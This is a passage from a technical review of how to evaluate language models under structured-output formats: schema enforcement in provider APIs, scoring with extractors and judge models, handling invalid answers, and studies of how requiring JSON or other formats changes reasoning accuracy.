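SHIM with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, was slightly faster than masking, probably because it avoided some long forced endings. The comparison puts ASAp, which had only 100 samples per grammar, at a disadvantage. But more samples would have made ASAp even slower, and on the full grammar for database queries it needed about 84 minutes for a single answer. In a second test, plain masking came closer to the target than SHIM and the other methods on one of the four database queries.

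**Training the language model itself.** *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's preferred answers fit the grammar. It rewards answers to which the original model assigns high probability and from which that model can reconstruct the input. Across three tasks, the trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the originals under ordinary masking, with no extra computation during generation. That may suit a product, but a researcher who wants to evaluate the original model would be measuring a different one.

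For a short advice question, discarding invalid answers is probably the best of these methods. It works with any API, since the researcher only leaves enforcement off, and the discarded answers show what the schema excludes. Most of the others need access to the model's token probabilities and to the software that builds the mask. None of these methods lets the model reason before the constraint applies or removes the effect of the format instruction, which accounts for most of the accuracy loss that Lee and colleagues measured.

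### What providers guarantee

In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer schema enforcement through their APIs. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) says that the API guarantees adherence to a schema and follows the order of its fields more closely than before. All three companies make promises about the structure of an answer, but not about how often the model returns each permitted value.

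Besides refusals, OpenAI and Anthropic both make an exception for answers that reach the token limit, which may stop in the middle of an object. Their rules differ in ways that can affect an evaluation:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | Not allowed, but a field can accept an empty value (null) | Up to 24 per request |
| Order of fields | As in the schema | Required fields first, then optional ones |
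| Number ranges | Enforced, but not available for fine-tuned models | Not enforced |
| Listed values | Always one from the list | One from the list, but capitalisation may differ |

Anthropic's API puts required fields before optional ones, so if "answer" is required and "reason" is optional, the answer comes first even when the schema lists the reason before it. Marking both as required prevents this. The API also doesn't enforce a range of 0 to 1 for a "confidence" field, so its value needs a separate check. OpenAI's API returns an error if a schema has a feature that the model doesn't support, so a researcher who compares a model before and after fine-tuning should leave number ranges out of the schema for both.

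Enforcing a schema can also make a model answer when it shouldn't. OpenAI warns that the model always tries to follow the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. The company recommends telling the model what to return in such cases, which is another reason to include a value like "decline".

A schema can also have different fields for different answers. Google's documentation shows a moderation schema with one set of fields for spam and another for legitimate messages. The business-plan schema could likewise require a "missing_fact" field only when the answer is "depends", which would keep some of the information lost in a bare verdict.

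Anthropic says that a schema field asking for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. In tests of Anthropic's models, the light instruction should therefore say "a short explanation" rather than "your reasoning". Otherwise some refusals might be caused by the schema and not by the question about the friend.

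## Scoring with validity checks, extractors and judge models

Schema enforcement does not prevent refusals, cut-off objects or wrong values, so a structured answer needs checking before it counts as a result. A free-form answer takes more work to check because the scorer first has to find the answer in the text.

### Three checks on a structured answer

A scorer should check whether the text parses as JSON, whether the object fits the schema, and whether the content is right. Under the light instruction for the business-plan question, these three answers each fail a different check:

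```
{"reason": "She would want to know", "answer": "yes"
{"reason": "She would want to know", "answer": "tell her"}
{"reason": "It would only hurt her, so say nothing", "answer": "yes"}
```

The first output has no closing brace and doesn't parse. The second parses, but "tell her" isn't a permitted value. The third is valid and counts towards the validity rate, but its reason contradicts its verdict, and a program that reads only the "answer" field won't detect this. If a question has a known answer, the content check compares the output with that answer. If the schema has enough fields, a program can also score the steps of an argument, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did with their deduction problems.

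Validity and accuracy are worth reporting separately because one can change without the other. In Lee and colleagues' tests of open-weight models, constrained decoding raised the validity rate from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. They could see both changes because they gave credit for a correct answer even in an invalid object. If they had counted every invalid answer as wrong, and if validity were unrelated to correctness, the accuracy figures would have been about 32% and 51%, and constrained decoding would have looked like a large improvement.

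The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a software package for evaluating models. *Structured Output*, a page of the Inspect documentation, tells developers always to parse and validate replies, even with the strict setting on, because some models don't follow it. The page's example asks for a colour as three numbers. The scorer tries to load the reply into an object with three integer fields, and compares the numbers with the right ones only if that works. A reply that fails to load counts as incorrect, but the scorer keeps the error message, so a researcher can later separate malformed objects from wrong colours.

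A single combined score hides this distinction. In March 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Structured outputs only 75% accurate* (2026) reported on a benchmark of structured answers, and the longer University of Waterloo's *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times* gave the same figure for the most advanced models. Both headlines suggest that one output in four is wrong, but the benchmark didn't measure that. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, tested 12 models on 2,035 tasks in 18 formats. For text formats such as JSON, each output received the score

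$$s = 0.2\, s_{\text{syntax}} + 0.8\, s_{\text{keyword}}$$

The syntax score is 1 if the output parses and 0 if it doesn't. The keyword score is the share of required elements, mostly named fields, that a program finds in the output. For formats that produce a picture or a web page, a vision-language model determines 70% of the score by answering questions about the result.

GPT-4o had the best average, 76.02, calculated from partial scores on very different tasks. When models wrote text formats from a description, GPT-4.1-mini scored 92.57, and most models scored above 90 on JSON. Less common formats, such as TOML (for configuration files) and Mermaid (for diagrams), lowered the averages.

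The keyword score mainly checks the schema, and does so incompletely. One sample task asks for a fictional article with exactly two authors and a whole number for the year. Its listed rules check for the second author's affiliation and for a year, but would not catch a third author or a year spelled out in words. Jiang and colleagues requested each format in the prompt and tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the benchmark provides little evidence about schema enforcement in current APIs.

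### Handling invalid answers

A researcher can treat an invalid answer in five ways, and each changes what the final figure means.

| Treatment | What the result measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | How often the model gives a right answer in a usable form | Mixes format errors with wrong answers |
| Drop | Accuracy among valid answers | Removes the answers that fitted the schema badly |
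| Retry | What the model answers once it complies | Favours answers that fit the schema |
| Repair | The content behind small syntax errors | The repair can change the answer |
| Fall back to text extraction | The content, whatever its format | The extractor adds errors of its own |

Counting invalid answers as wrong makes sense for a product whose software would crash on them, but less sense for measuring a behaviour. If a malformed object contains a recommendation to tell the friend, the label "did not recommend candour" is false.

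Dropping unparseable replies does little harm when they are rare. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a study of models playing simple games, excluded replies without a recognisable choice, which were less than 1% of the total. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) also excluded unparseable answers, on the grounds that they reflect failures of the model, not the parser. That seems a better reason to count them as wrong. Nearly half of the failures in its hand-checked sample were replies with several contradictory answers, which would earn no credit in an exam.

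Retrying a question until the model gives a valid answer produces the same result, on average, as dropping the invalid answers to that question. Retrying is the rejection sampling described in the previous section. Over many questions the two methods differ, because retrying gives each question its full weight but dropping leaves fewer answers to the questions that often get invalid ones. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which studies how models update probabilities, allows one retry and then records the answer as missing.

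*Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) has several models revise their estimates over many turns. If retries keep failing, its software reuses the model's previous estimate, which can make a failing model appear to have a stable estimate. The main results did not change when the paper checked for this effect on one task, but it notes that such checks cannot show what the missing replies would have contained.

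Adding a missing brace or removing code markers is a safe repair, because only one reading is possible. Filling in a missing value is riskier. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models stand in for survey respondents, and one prompt tells the model to give each option a probability. If the model leaves an option out, the parser sets that option's probability to zero and rescales the rest. That zero may be wrong, because the model might have given the option a higher probability if it had included it.

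Falling back to text extraction recovers the most answers. Lee and colleagues parsed the object first and searched the text for an answer only when parsing failed. *ABCD* tries several search patterns in turn on multiple-choice answers. The first pattern matches over 95% of most models' outputs but only 70–80% of outputs from two DeepSeek models, so using it alone would have lost at least a fifth of those two models' answers. When every pattern fails, *ABCD* picks an option at random, which sometimes credits a model with an answer it never gave.

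### Bounds for the missing answers

Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 questions like the one about the business plan and counts how often it recommends candour. Forty answers are invalid, and 96 of the 160 valid ones recommend candour. If the researcher drops the invalid answers, the rate is 60%.

If none of the 40 would have recommended candour, the true figure is 96/200, or 48%. If all of them would have, it is 136/200, or 68%. In general, if *v* is the validity rate and *r* is the rate of the behaviour among valid answers, then

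$$vr \;\le\; \text{rate among all answers} \;\le\; vr + (1 - v)$$

The gap between the bounds equals the share of invalid answers, here 20 percentage points. Asking more questions doesn't narrow this gap, but it does reduce the sampling error, which is about 8 points either way for 160 answers. *Hearsay or Fact?* accounts for both by replacing each missing value with the one least favourable to its conclusion and then recalculating the statistical interval.

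These bounds matter because failures are rarely random, so the invalid answers may differ from the valid ones and 60% may not be a fair estimate. *AMEL* (2026) studied whether earlier messages in a conversation, such as a run of "yes" verdicts, change a model's next yes-or-no judgement. Its parser could not extract a verdict from 7.09% of 84,088 answers. The failure rate was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Qwen and Claude tended to write long conditional answers that began with phrases such as "This depends on".

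Dropping those answers removes the cases in which a model hedged, which makes the model look more decided than it is. Failure rates in *AMEL* also varied by experimental condition, from 6.29% after a run of "no" verdicts to 9.71% in the baseline, so comparing conditions means comparing slightly different selections of answers.

Other failures have technical causes. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, lists its missing outputs by model. Gemma 26B returned two empty replies and four without the expected answer field, while Ministral Base left 22 final answers blank for unrecorded reasons. If a scorer stores only "invalid", researchers can't distinguish refusals from timeouts, and alignment researchers may want to count the refusals.

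*AMEL* also calculates bounds, but calls both extremes implausible because every unreadable answer would have to point the same way. This is a fair objection to treating 48% or 68% as a likely value. Reading the invalid answers usually helps more than arguing about them. Suppose a person can understand 30 of the 40, and 12 of those recommend candour. The count rises to 108, with 10 answers still unknown, and the bounds narrow to 54% and 59%, which excludes the original estimate of 60%.

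A researcher who has no time to read the answers can at least report results both with invalid answers dropped and with each one counted as a failed prediction. *When Synthetic Users Fail* does this, dropping invalid answers in its main results. The two sets of results agree wherever invalid answers are rare.

### Pattern-matching extractors

Free-form answers have no validity rate, but a program can still fail to read them. The extractors that need the least compute use regular expressions, which are search patterns such as the words "answer is" followed by a letter. A second program, often called a rule-based verifier, then compares the extracted answer with the correct one.

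A careful extractor can work well on suitable questions. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* describes one that looks for a boxed answer first and then tries other patterns. In a hand-checked sample of 500 replies, it extracted an answer from 98.7%, with a false-positive rate of 0.9%.

Simple extractors can fail systematically. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a published extractor for a multilingual mathematics test. The extractor takes the last number after a fixed phrase, treats a full stop as a decimal point, and drops the zeros after it. German uses the full stop to separate thousands, so the extractor would turn "1.000", meaning one thousand, into 1. A model can then appear worse at mathematics in German than in English even when it gives the same answer in both.

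Even after successful extraction, the comparison with the expected answer can go wrong. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct mathematical answers that rule-based verifiers may reject, such as one that ends in "∞" where the expected answer ends in "+∞", and one that differs only in the spacing in f(x) = 2x. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that three widely available verifiers all marked some correct answers wrong. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared several verifiers by hand and found that two of them rejected more correct answers and accepted more wrong ones than Math-Verify, a more flexible library. Math-Verify still had trouble with unusual formatting and with problems that have several answers.

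Errors also vary by model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates accuracy lost because an extractor found no answer from accuracy lost in the comparison that follows extraction. Larger models tended to make fewer formatting errors, so a strict extractor can exaggerate a large model's lead over a small one. It can also exaggerate the gain from training, as in Lyu's comparison of two extractors.

### Matching against a reference answer

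Answer matching uses a second language model to score the tested model's free-form answer. The second model receives the question, that answer and a reference answer, and decides only whether the two answers mean the same thing. It doesn't need to solve the problem itself.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) proposed replacing multiple-choice tests with answer matching in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Multiple-choice tests are easy to score but can reward the wrong skill. They trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

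They measured the agreement between each scoring method and the true results with Scott's π:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P<sub>o</sub>* is the observed rate of agreement and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the rate expected by chance. The correction matters when most answers are correct. If 90% of answers are correct, a scorer that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its π is about −0.05.

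The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B on hard competition mathematics, where a rule-based verifier supplied the true results.

| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 matching against a reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching against a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
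| Most probable option, without showing the options | 0.07 |

In the table, a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did far better than a 671-billion-parameter judge that had no reference answer. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often gave credit for different questions. Judging options separately could therefore be good enough for estimating an average but useless for selecting individual answers as training data.

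On science and general knowledge questions, small Qwen3 matchers agreed with human grades almost as well as two human graders agreed with each other. The judges without a reference were too lenient, and over 80% of the strongest ones' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

These results apply to questions with one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues had to remove more than half of the multiple-choice questions, because many made no sense without the options or had several good answers. They also didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or listing several. The business-plan question has no reference answer, so matching can't score it directly.

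### Trained verifiers and judge models

A trained verifier is usually a small model that has learned from graded examples to compare an answer with a reference. It costs less to run than a large judge and tolerates more variation in wording than a rule. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared two verifiers on about 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted. The rule-based verifier accepted only 22.2% of them, while the trained verifier accepted 78.7%. The rule-based verifier did worst on answers that were lists or text.

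This comparison favors lenient verifiers because it contains only answers that Gemini accepted, so a verifier that accepted everything would score 100%. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) examined examples of errors by both strict rules and judge models. A strict rule rejected "f(x) = 2x" because the model had put it in a box, while OpenAI's o3, used as a judge, gave credit for sets of solutions that were only partly correct. The paper's method therefore uses the rule to sort answers into correct and incorrect, and a model's score to rank the answers within each group.

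Long answers need a score for quality as well as correctness. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained a scorer called PrefBERT for this purpose. It has 150 million parameters and learned from 19,000 examples, each with a reference answer, a generated answer and a rating *s* from 1 to 5. PrefBERT takes both answers as input and predicts the rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1 as (*s* − 1)/4.

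They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with these predictions as rewards and compared it with the same model trained on scores from GRM, a reward model about 20 times the size of PrefBERT. GPT-4, as the judge, rated answers from all the models on a scale of 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors then rated a smaller sample without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Model | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
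|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Trained with GRM | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Trained with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

In GPT-4's ratings, training with GRM improved the model as much as training with PrefBERT did, but in the human ratings it made the model worse. The likely reason is length, since people found the 710-word answers bloated. The published human averages contain an error, because PrefBERT's overall rating is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets. But people preferred its answers to GRM's on all three, so the ranking seems sound.

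PrefBERT may score answers higher for their formatting. The model trained with it used Markdown, a notation for headings and lists, in 81% of its answers, up from 29% before training. The annotators often found such answers easier to read, so the change could be a real improvement, but a study of answer formats would need to control for it.

One way to check whether formatting affects a judge model's ratings is to remove it and score the text again. Lee and colleagues did this when a judge model gave lower ratings to writing in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Ratings of the plain text were about as low, so the markup alone didn't explain the lower ratings.

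Programs also have to parse the verdicts of judge models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 verdicts from seven judge models, and 5.8% were unreadable, with a rate of 23% for the smallest judge. The choice between counting these verdicts as positive, counting them as negative and dropping them changed the estimated error rate by up to 6 percentage points, but by less than 2 points for five of the seven judges.

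For the question about the friend's business plan, a judge model is the practical way to score free-form answers. It should probably classify each answer as "yes", "no", "depends" or "decline" rather than rate the advice. Classifying only requires understanding the answer, while a rating also reflects the model's biases about candour and towards long replies. A person should check the judge by labelling a sample by hand, including some answers like "Tell her, but kindly".

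### When scoring errors reverse a comparison

An extractor that misses the same share of correct answers in every format lowers all the scores but leaves their order unchanged. The order can change when the shares differ.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in free form and 76% in JSON. The extractor misses 10% of the correct free-form answers, because their wording varies, but only 1% of the correct JSON answers. The measured scores are

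$$0.80 \times 0.90 = 72\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.76 \times 0.99 \approx 75\%$$

Free-form answers were 4 points more accurate, but JSON appears to be 3 points better because the extractor misses some correct free-form answers. With these accuracies, JSON scores higher whenever the extractor misses more than about 6% of them.

Scoring errors can also penalize structured formats. Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a deterministic, rule-based extractor, which missed more correct answers in structured formats than in free form. They then gave every answer, along with the reference answer, to the same judge model, GPT-5.4 nano, rather than write a separate extractor for each format, because some extractors might have been more lenient than others. With the judge, the average accuracy loss from structured formats fell from 10.1 to 6.6 percentage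 points, so the extractor had caused about a third of the loss first measured.

The next table is based on the counts in their appendix, which cover ten models without constrained decoding. The last column treats the judge's verdicts as correct.

| Format | Accuracy, extractor | Accuracy, judge | Correct answers the extractor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free form | 80.3% | 83.5% | 4.0% |
| JSON | 74.4% | 78.7% | 5.6% |
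| XML | 74.8% | 79.5% | 6.1% |
| LaTeX | 73.9% | 79.6% | 7.3% |
| Markdown | 71.9% | 82.3% | 12.8% |

Markdown has the lowest accuracy when the extractor scores the answers, but the highest of the four structured formats when the judge model scores them. With the judge, its gap to free form shrinks from 8.4 points to 1.2. JSON's gap shrinks only from 5.9 points to 4.8, so most of that loss isn't a scoring error.

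The answers the extractor missed seem to differ from the reference only in format. It rejected "10%" where the reference was "10", and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where it was "3,5,7". It rarely accepted a wrong answer, though it once accepted a reply that mentioned the right number early on and then gave a different final answer. The judge could also have made mistakes, and it was one of the ten models under test. But Lee and colleagues still found a loss among the open-weight models on the other two reasoning benchmarks, where the answers were single letters and they used no judge.

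Checking a small sample by hand can reveal this kind of error. In the invented example, a person who reads 100 rejected answers in each format would find about 29 correct ones in free form and 3 in JSON. Those shares are enough to recover the true scores of 80% and 76%, provided the extractor doesn't also accept wrong answers. Reading a sample of accepted answers from each format would show whether it does.

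## Measuring how a required format changes accuracy

Once the scorer treats both formats alike, researchers can measure whether the format changes a model's accuracy. The business-plan question has no correct answer, so studies of accuracy use questions that have one, mostly in mathematics, logic and science. Some report that requiring JSON lowers accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, and others report almost no effect. Much of the disagreement comes from other changes made along with the format.

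### The paired comparison

In the basic experiment, a researcher asks one model the same questions twice, once with a free-form prompt and once with a format instruction. The task description, worked examples, token limit and sampling settings stay the same. The model also gets the same room to reason in both conditions. If the free-form prompt asks for reasoning before the answer, the schema needs a reasoning field before its answer field. The researcher then compares the two answers to each question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't favour either format.

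Researchers should test both formats in the same period, because a model's accuracy can shift between batches. Fan ran the same free-form prompt on GPT-4o-mini in several batches, and accuracy on the same 100 problems varied by up to about 6 points. Comparing last month's free-form results with this month's JSON results could therefore show a difference of that size even if format had no effect.

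McNemar's test is a standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong results. Fan applied it to Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The model solved 128 of them (96.2%) in free form and 121 (91.0%) in JSON, a difference of 7 in 133. His published figures give these counts:

| | JSON correct | JSON wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free form correct | 118 | 10 |
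| Free form wrong | 3 | 2 |

The 120 problems with the same result in both formats provide no evidence about which format is better. The test uses only the other 13. If format made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour free form or JSON, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{13}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{13} = \frac{756}{8192} \approx 0.092$$

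This p-value is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the result is not statistically significant. The same difference of 7 would have been significant with a split of 7 to 0 (p = 0.016), but not with a split of 30 to 23 (p ≈ 0.41). If twice as many problems had produced a split of 20 to 6, p would have been 0.009. The AIME result is therefore compatible both with no effect and with a real loss that 133 problems were too few to confirm.

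Accuracy can also stay almost the same while many individual results change. On 500 mathematics problems from HLE, a very hard exam, Opus 4.7 solved 41 only in free form and 40 only in JSON. Its accuracy was only 0.2 points lower in JSON, although 81 results changed. Some results would also change between two free-form runs, so a second free-form run is a useful baseline.

A format instruction often changes what the model has to write as well as how it writes it. The heavy instruction for the business-plan question makes the model restate the question, list the people affected and weigh each consideration. If its verdicts differ from those under a one-line prompt, this extra work, rather than the JSON, could be the cause.

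If a JSON prompt asks for more content than the free-form prompt, researchers can add a third prompt that asks for the same content as the JSON prompt in ordinary paragraphs. The difference in accuracy between the free-form prompt and the third prompt measures the effect of the extra content, and the difference between the third prompt and the JSON prompt measures the effect of the format. Researchers who don't use this control should at least limit the schema to what the free-form prompt asks for, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer.

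### The first study and the replies

Tam and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. They combined three task descriptions with three versions of each format instruction to reduce the influence of any one wording. On the reasoning tasks, accuracy generally fell as the format became stricter, and JSON mode did worst in most cases. On the classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive with prose and sometimes better. They suggest that JSON mode helps with classification by narrowing the possible answers.

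They also tested a prompt that only names JSON as the format, a case that Lee and colleagues later left out. The table shows percentage accuracy on grade-school mathematics, averaged over the prompt versions.

| Model | Prose | JSON, no schema | JSON with a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
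| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

For three of the four models, prescribing the fields lowered accuracy more than asking for JSON did. But Claude's 23.4% probably doesn't measure its reasoning, because about 60% of its JSON answers on this task failed to parse. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors don't explain the general pattern, and their evidence is good for Llama, though it doesn't apply to Claude's score. On the task of joining the last letters of words, only 0.15% of Llama's JSON answers failed to parse, yet its accuracy was 38 points lower than in prose.

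The company .txt, which sells software for structured generation, published a rebuttal by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B and found slightly higher accuracy with structured generation on all of them: 78% against 77% on grade-school mathematics, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking objects as people swap them.

His main objection is to the prompts. One of Tam and colleagues' JSON-mode prompts told the model "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields, while their free-form prompt described its answer format exactly. A model that had to guess the required structure could lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to JSON.

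Kurt also objected to using Claude 3 Haiku as the extractor for free-form answers. On one stored set of Llama's answers, a strict search pattern gave an accuracy of 35%, Claude gave 57%, and a few looser patterns gave 61%. The choice of extractor changed the free-form score by up to 26 points, far more than any format difference he measured.

In his JSON test on last letters, both runs used a prompt that asked for JSON, but only one enforced it. The rise from 73% to 77% therefore measures the effect of constrained decoding, not the effect of asking for JSON. That rise is 6 more correct answers out of 150, which would be statistically significant only if no answer had changed from right to wrong. The questions were about four names, and the enforced schema required exactly four capital letters, which ruled out some wrong answers.

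Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed the same problem with the prompts. He rewrote them so that the free-form version asked for reasoning followed by a line beginning "ANSWER:" and the structured version asked for two JSON fields. Llama 3 8B still did about as well or slightly better with structured outputs. He then tested GPT-4o-mini, with and without three worked examples in the prompt. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

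| Task | Free form, no examples | Enforced schema, no examples | Free form, 3 examples | Enforced schema, 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 94.3 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| Last letters | 87.3 | 87.3 | 92.0 | 93.3 |
| Shuffled objects | 95.1 | 89.8 | 92.7 | 65.9 |

Accuracy was nearly the same in both formats on two tasks. On shuffled objects, the enforced schema lowered accuracy by 5 points without examples and 27 with them, and Castillo could not fully close the gap by improving the prompts. His free-form extractor was a little more lenient because it removed trailing commas and full stops, but this seems unlikely to explain a 27-point drop.

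Free-form scores also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. On shuffled objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.9% with the prompts from Tam and colleagues and 95.1% with Castillo's. That 12-point difference is more than twice the format gap Castillo found without examples.

The rebuttal was right that the prompts were unequal, but its result for Llama did not hold for every model and task. All the models tested are now old, so the exchange is more useful as a guide to experimental design than as evidence about current systems.

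### GPT-4o on eight datasets

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) matched the prompts more closely in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o eight sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics, financial inference and code compilation, and asked for answers in plain text, JSON, XML or YAML (another text format for data). Every format had the same two parts, the reasoning and the answer.

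They also reworded the system prompt and ran McNemar's test separately for each wording, to guard against a conclusion that holds for only one. They combined the results with Stouffer's method, which converts each p-value into a number of standard deviations and adds these up. They chose this method because it can account for the same questions appearing under every wording.

They report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Eight datasets and three formats make only 24 comparisons, however, and the total counts each one twice, at significance levels of 0.05 and 0.1. Three of the 24 showed an effect at either level:

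| Task and format | Plain text | Structured format | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled objects, JSON | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.030 |
| Last letters, YAML | 94.0% | 97.7% | 0.039 |
| Code compilation, YAML | 83.1% | 79.1% | 0.051 |

One of these effects is a gain. Chance would produce about one significant result at the 0.05 level in 24 comparisons, and there were two. The evidence for any format effect in this experiment is therefore weaker than it seems from "5 of 48".

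But the experiment could also have missed real effects. On questions about operating computer systems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 25% in plain text to 33% in JSON, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.179). A change of 8 points would matter to most researchers, so the comparison was probably too imprecise to rule out an effect of practical size. On four of the eight datasets, GPT-4o was right more than 88% of the time in plain text, and tasks that easy may not show whether a format interferes with difficult reasoning.

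This study's advantages over the others are its matched templates and its several wordings. The word "causal" doesn't set it apart, because in all of these experiments the researcher chooses the format, which allows a causal conclusion as long as nothing else changes with the format.

Yuan and colleagues also tested other models. GPT-4.1 was mostly unaffected by format but, like GPT-4o, was vulnerable on shuffled objects. Castillo found a loss for GPT-4o-mini on the same task. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it writes its visible answer, was consistently resistant to format effects. Among small models, format or instruction had an effect in 7 of 24 scenarios, and on some tasks these models followed the required structure less than half the time.

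### Ten models and four formats

Lee and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on ten newer models. Six were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and four were closed, available only through an API. The questions were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate science questions and 500 logic puzzles, from three reasoning benchmarks. Each model answered in free form and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with hidden reasoning switched off in the main comparison.

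Each of the six open-weight models answered three benchmarks in four formats, both with and without constrained decoding, which gives 6 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 144 comparisons. McNemar's test found a significant difference in 76 of them, with 72 losses and 4 gains in accuracy. If format had no effect, about 7 of the 144 would be significant by chance, split roughly evenly between losses and gains.

Of the significant losses, 40 were in mathematics, 26 in the logic puzzles and only 6 in graduate science. The science count is low partly because that benchmark is the smallest, and a loss is hard to confirm with 198 questions. Qwen3-32B, for example, lost an average of 7 points there when the prompt asked for JSON.

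The next table shows each model's accuracy in free form and its average change, in percentage points, across the benchmarks and formats.

| Model | Free form | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
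| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models in the table are open-weight, and each lost accuracy on average. Larger size did little to reduce the loss, since Qwen3-32B lost more than the two smallest models. Among the closed models, GPT-5 nano had a similar loss, but the three newer ones were slightly more accurate when the prompt asked for a structure and the software did not enforce it.

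The results for these models varied between tasks. Most of the average gain for GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast came from the logic puzzles, while GPT-5.4 nano lost up to 4 points on some science and mathematics formats. Lee and colleagues could not determine why a required format harms the newer models less. The models' developers may have trained them on structured outputs, or the difference may be a by-product of other training. All three are small, cheap models from three companies, so the results don't show that closed models in general avoid the harm.

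The main reasoning results use right-or-wrong answers, but the loss also appeared in open-ended writing. Lee and colleagues had a judge model rate the quality of answers with and without LaTeX, then compared the ratings using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test for graded scores. The effect was significant in 36 of 40 comparisons. For instance, Qwen3-32B's rating fell from 56.7% to 49.9% when it had to write in LaTeX.

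### The prompt and the decoder

To find the source of the loss, Lee and colleagues compared three conditions: free-form answers, a prompt with the schema and examples, and the same prompt with constrained decoding. For the open-weight models, the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. The prompt therefore accounted for about 70% of the total loss.

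Tests on individual combinations gave similar results. Of 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format, 39 showed a significant effect. The effect came from the prompt alone in 24, from both the prompt and the decoder in 12, and from the decoder alone in 3.

These figures apply only when the prompt already describes the format. Lee and colleagues left out the fourth possible condition, constrained decoding with a plain prompt, because it produced incoherent text. A developer who enforces a schema without describing it in the prompt should expect the decoder to have an effect larger than 1.6 points. The JSON-mode prompt that Kurt criticised may have caused a similar problem.

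Separating the effect of the prompt from that of the decoder also clarifies the dispute over Llama 3 8B. Kurt compared enforced and unenforced JSON using the same prompt, so his comparison could not detect any loss caused by the prompt itself. A claim that "structured generation doesn't hurt" can therefore be true of enforcing JSON during decoding, even if the instruction to write JSON lowers accuracy.

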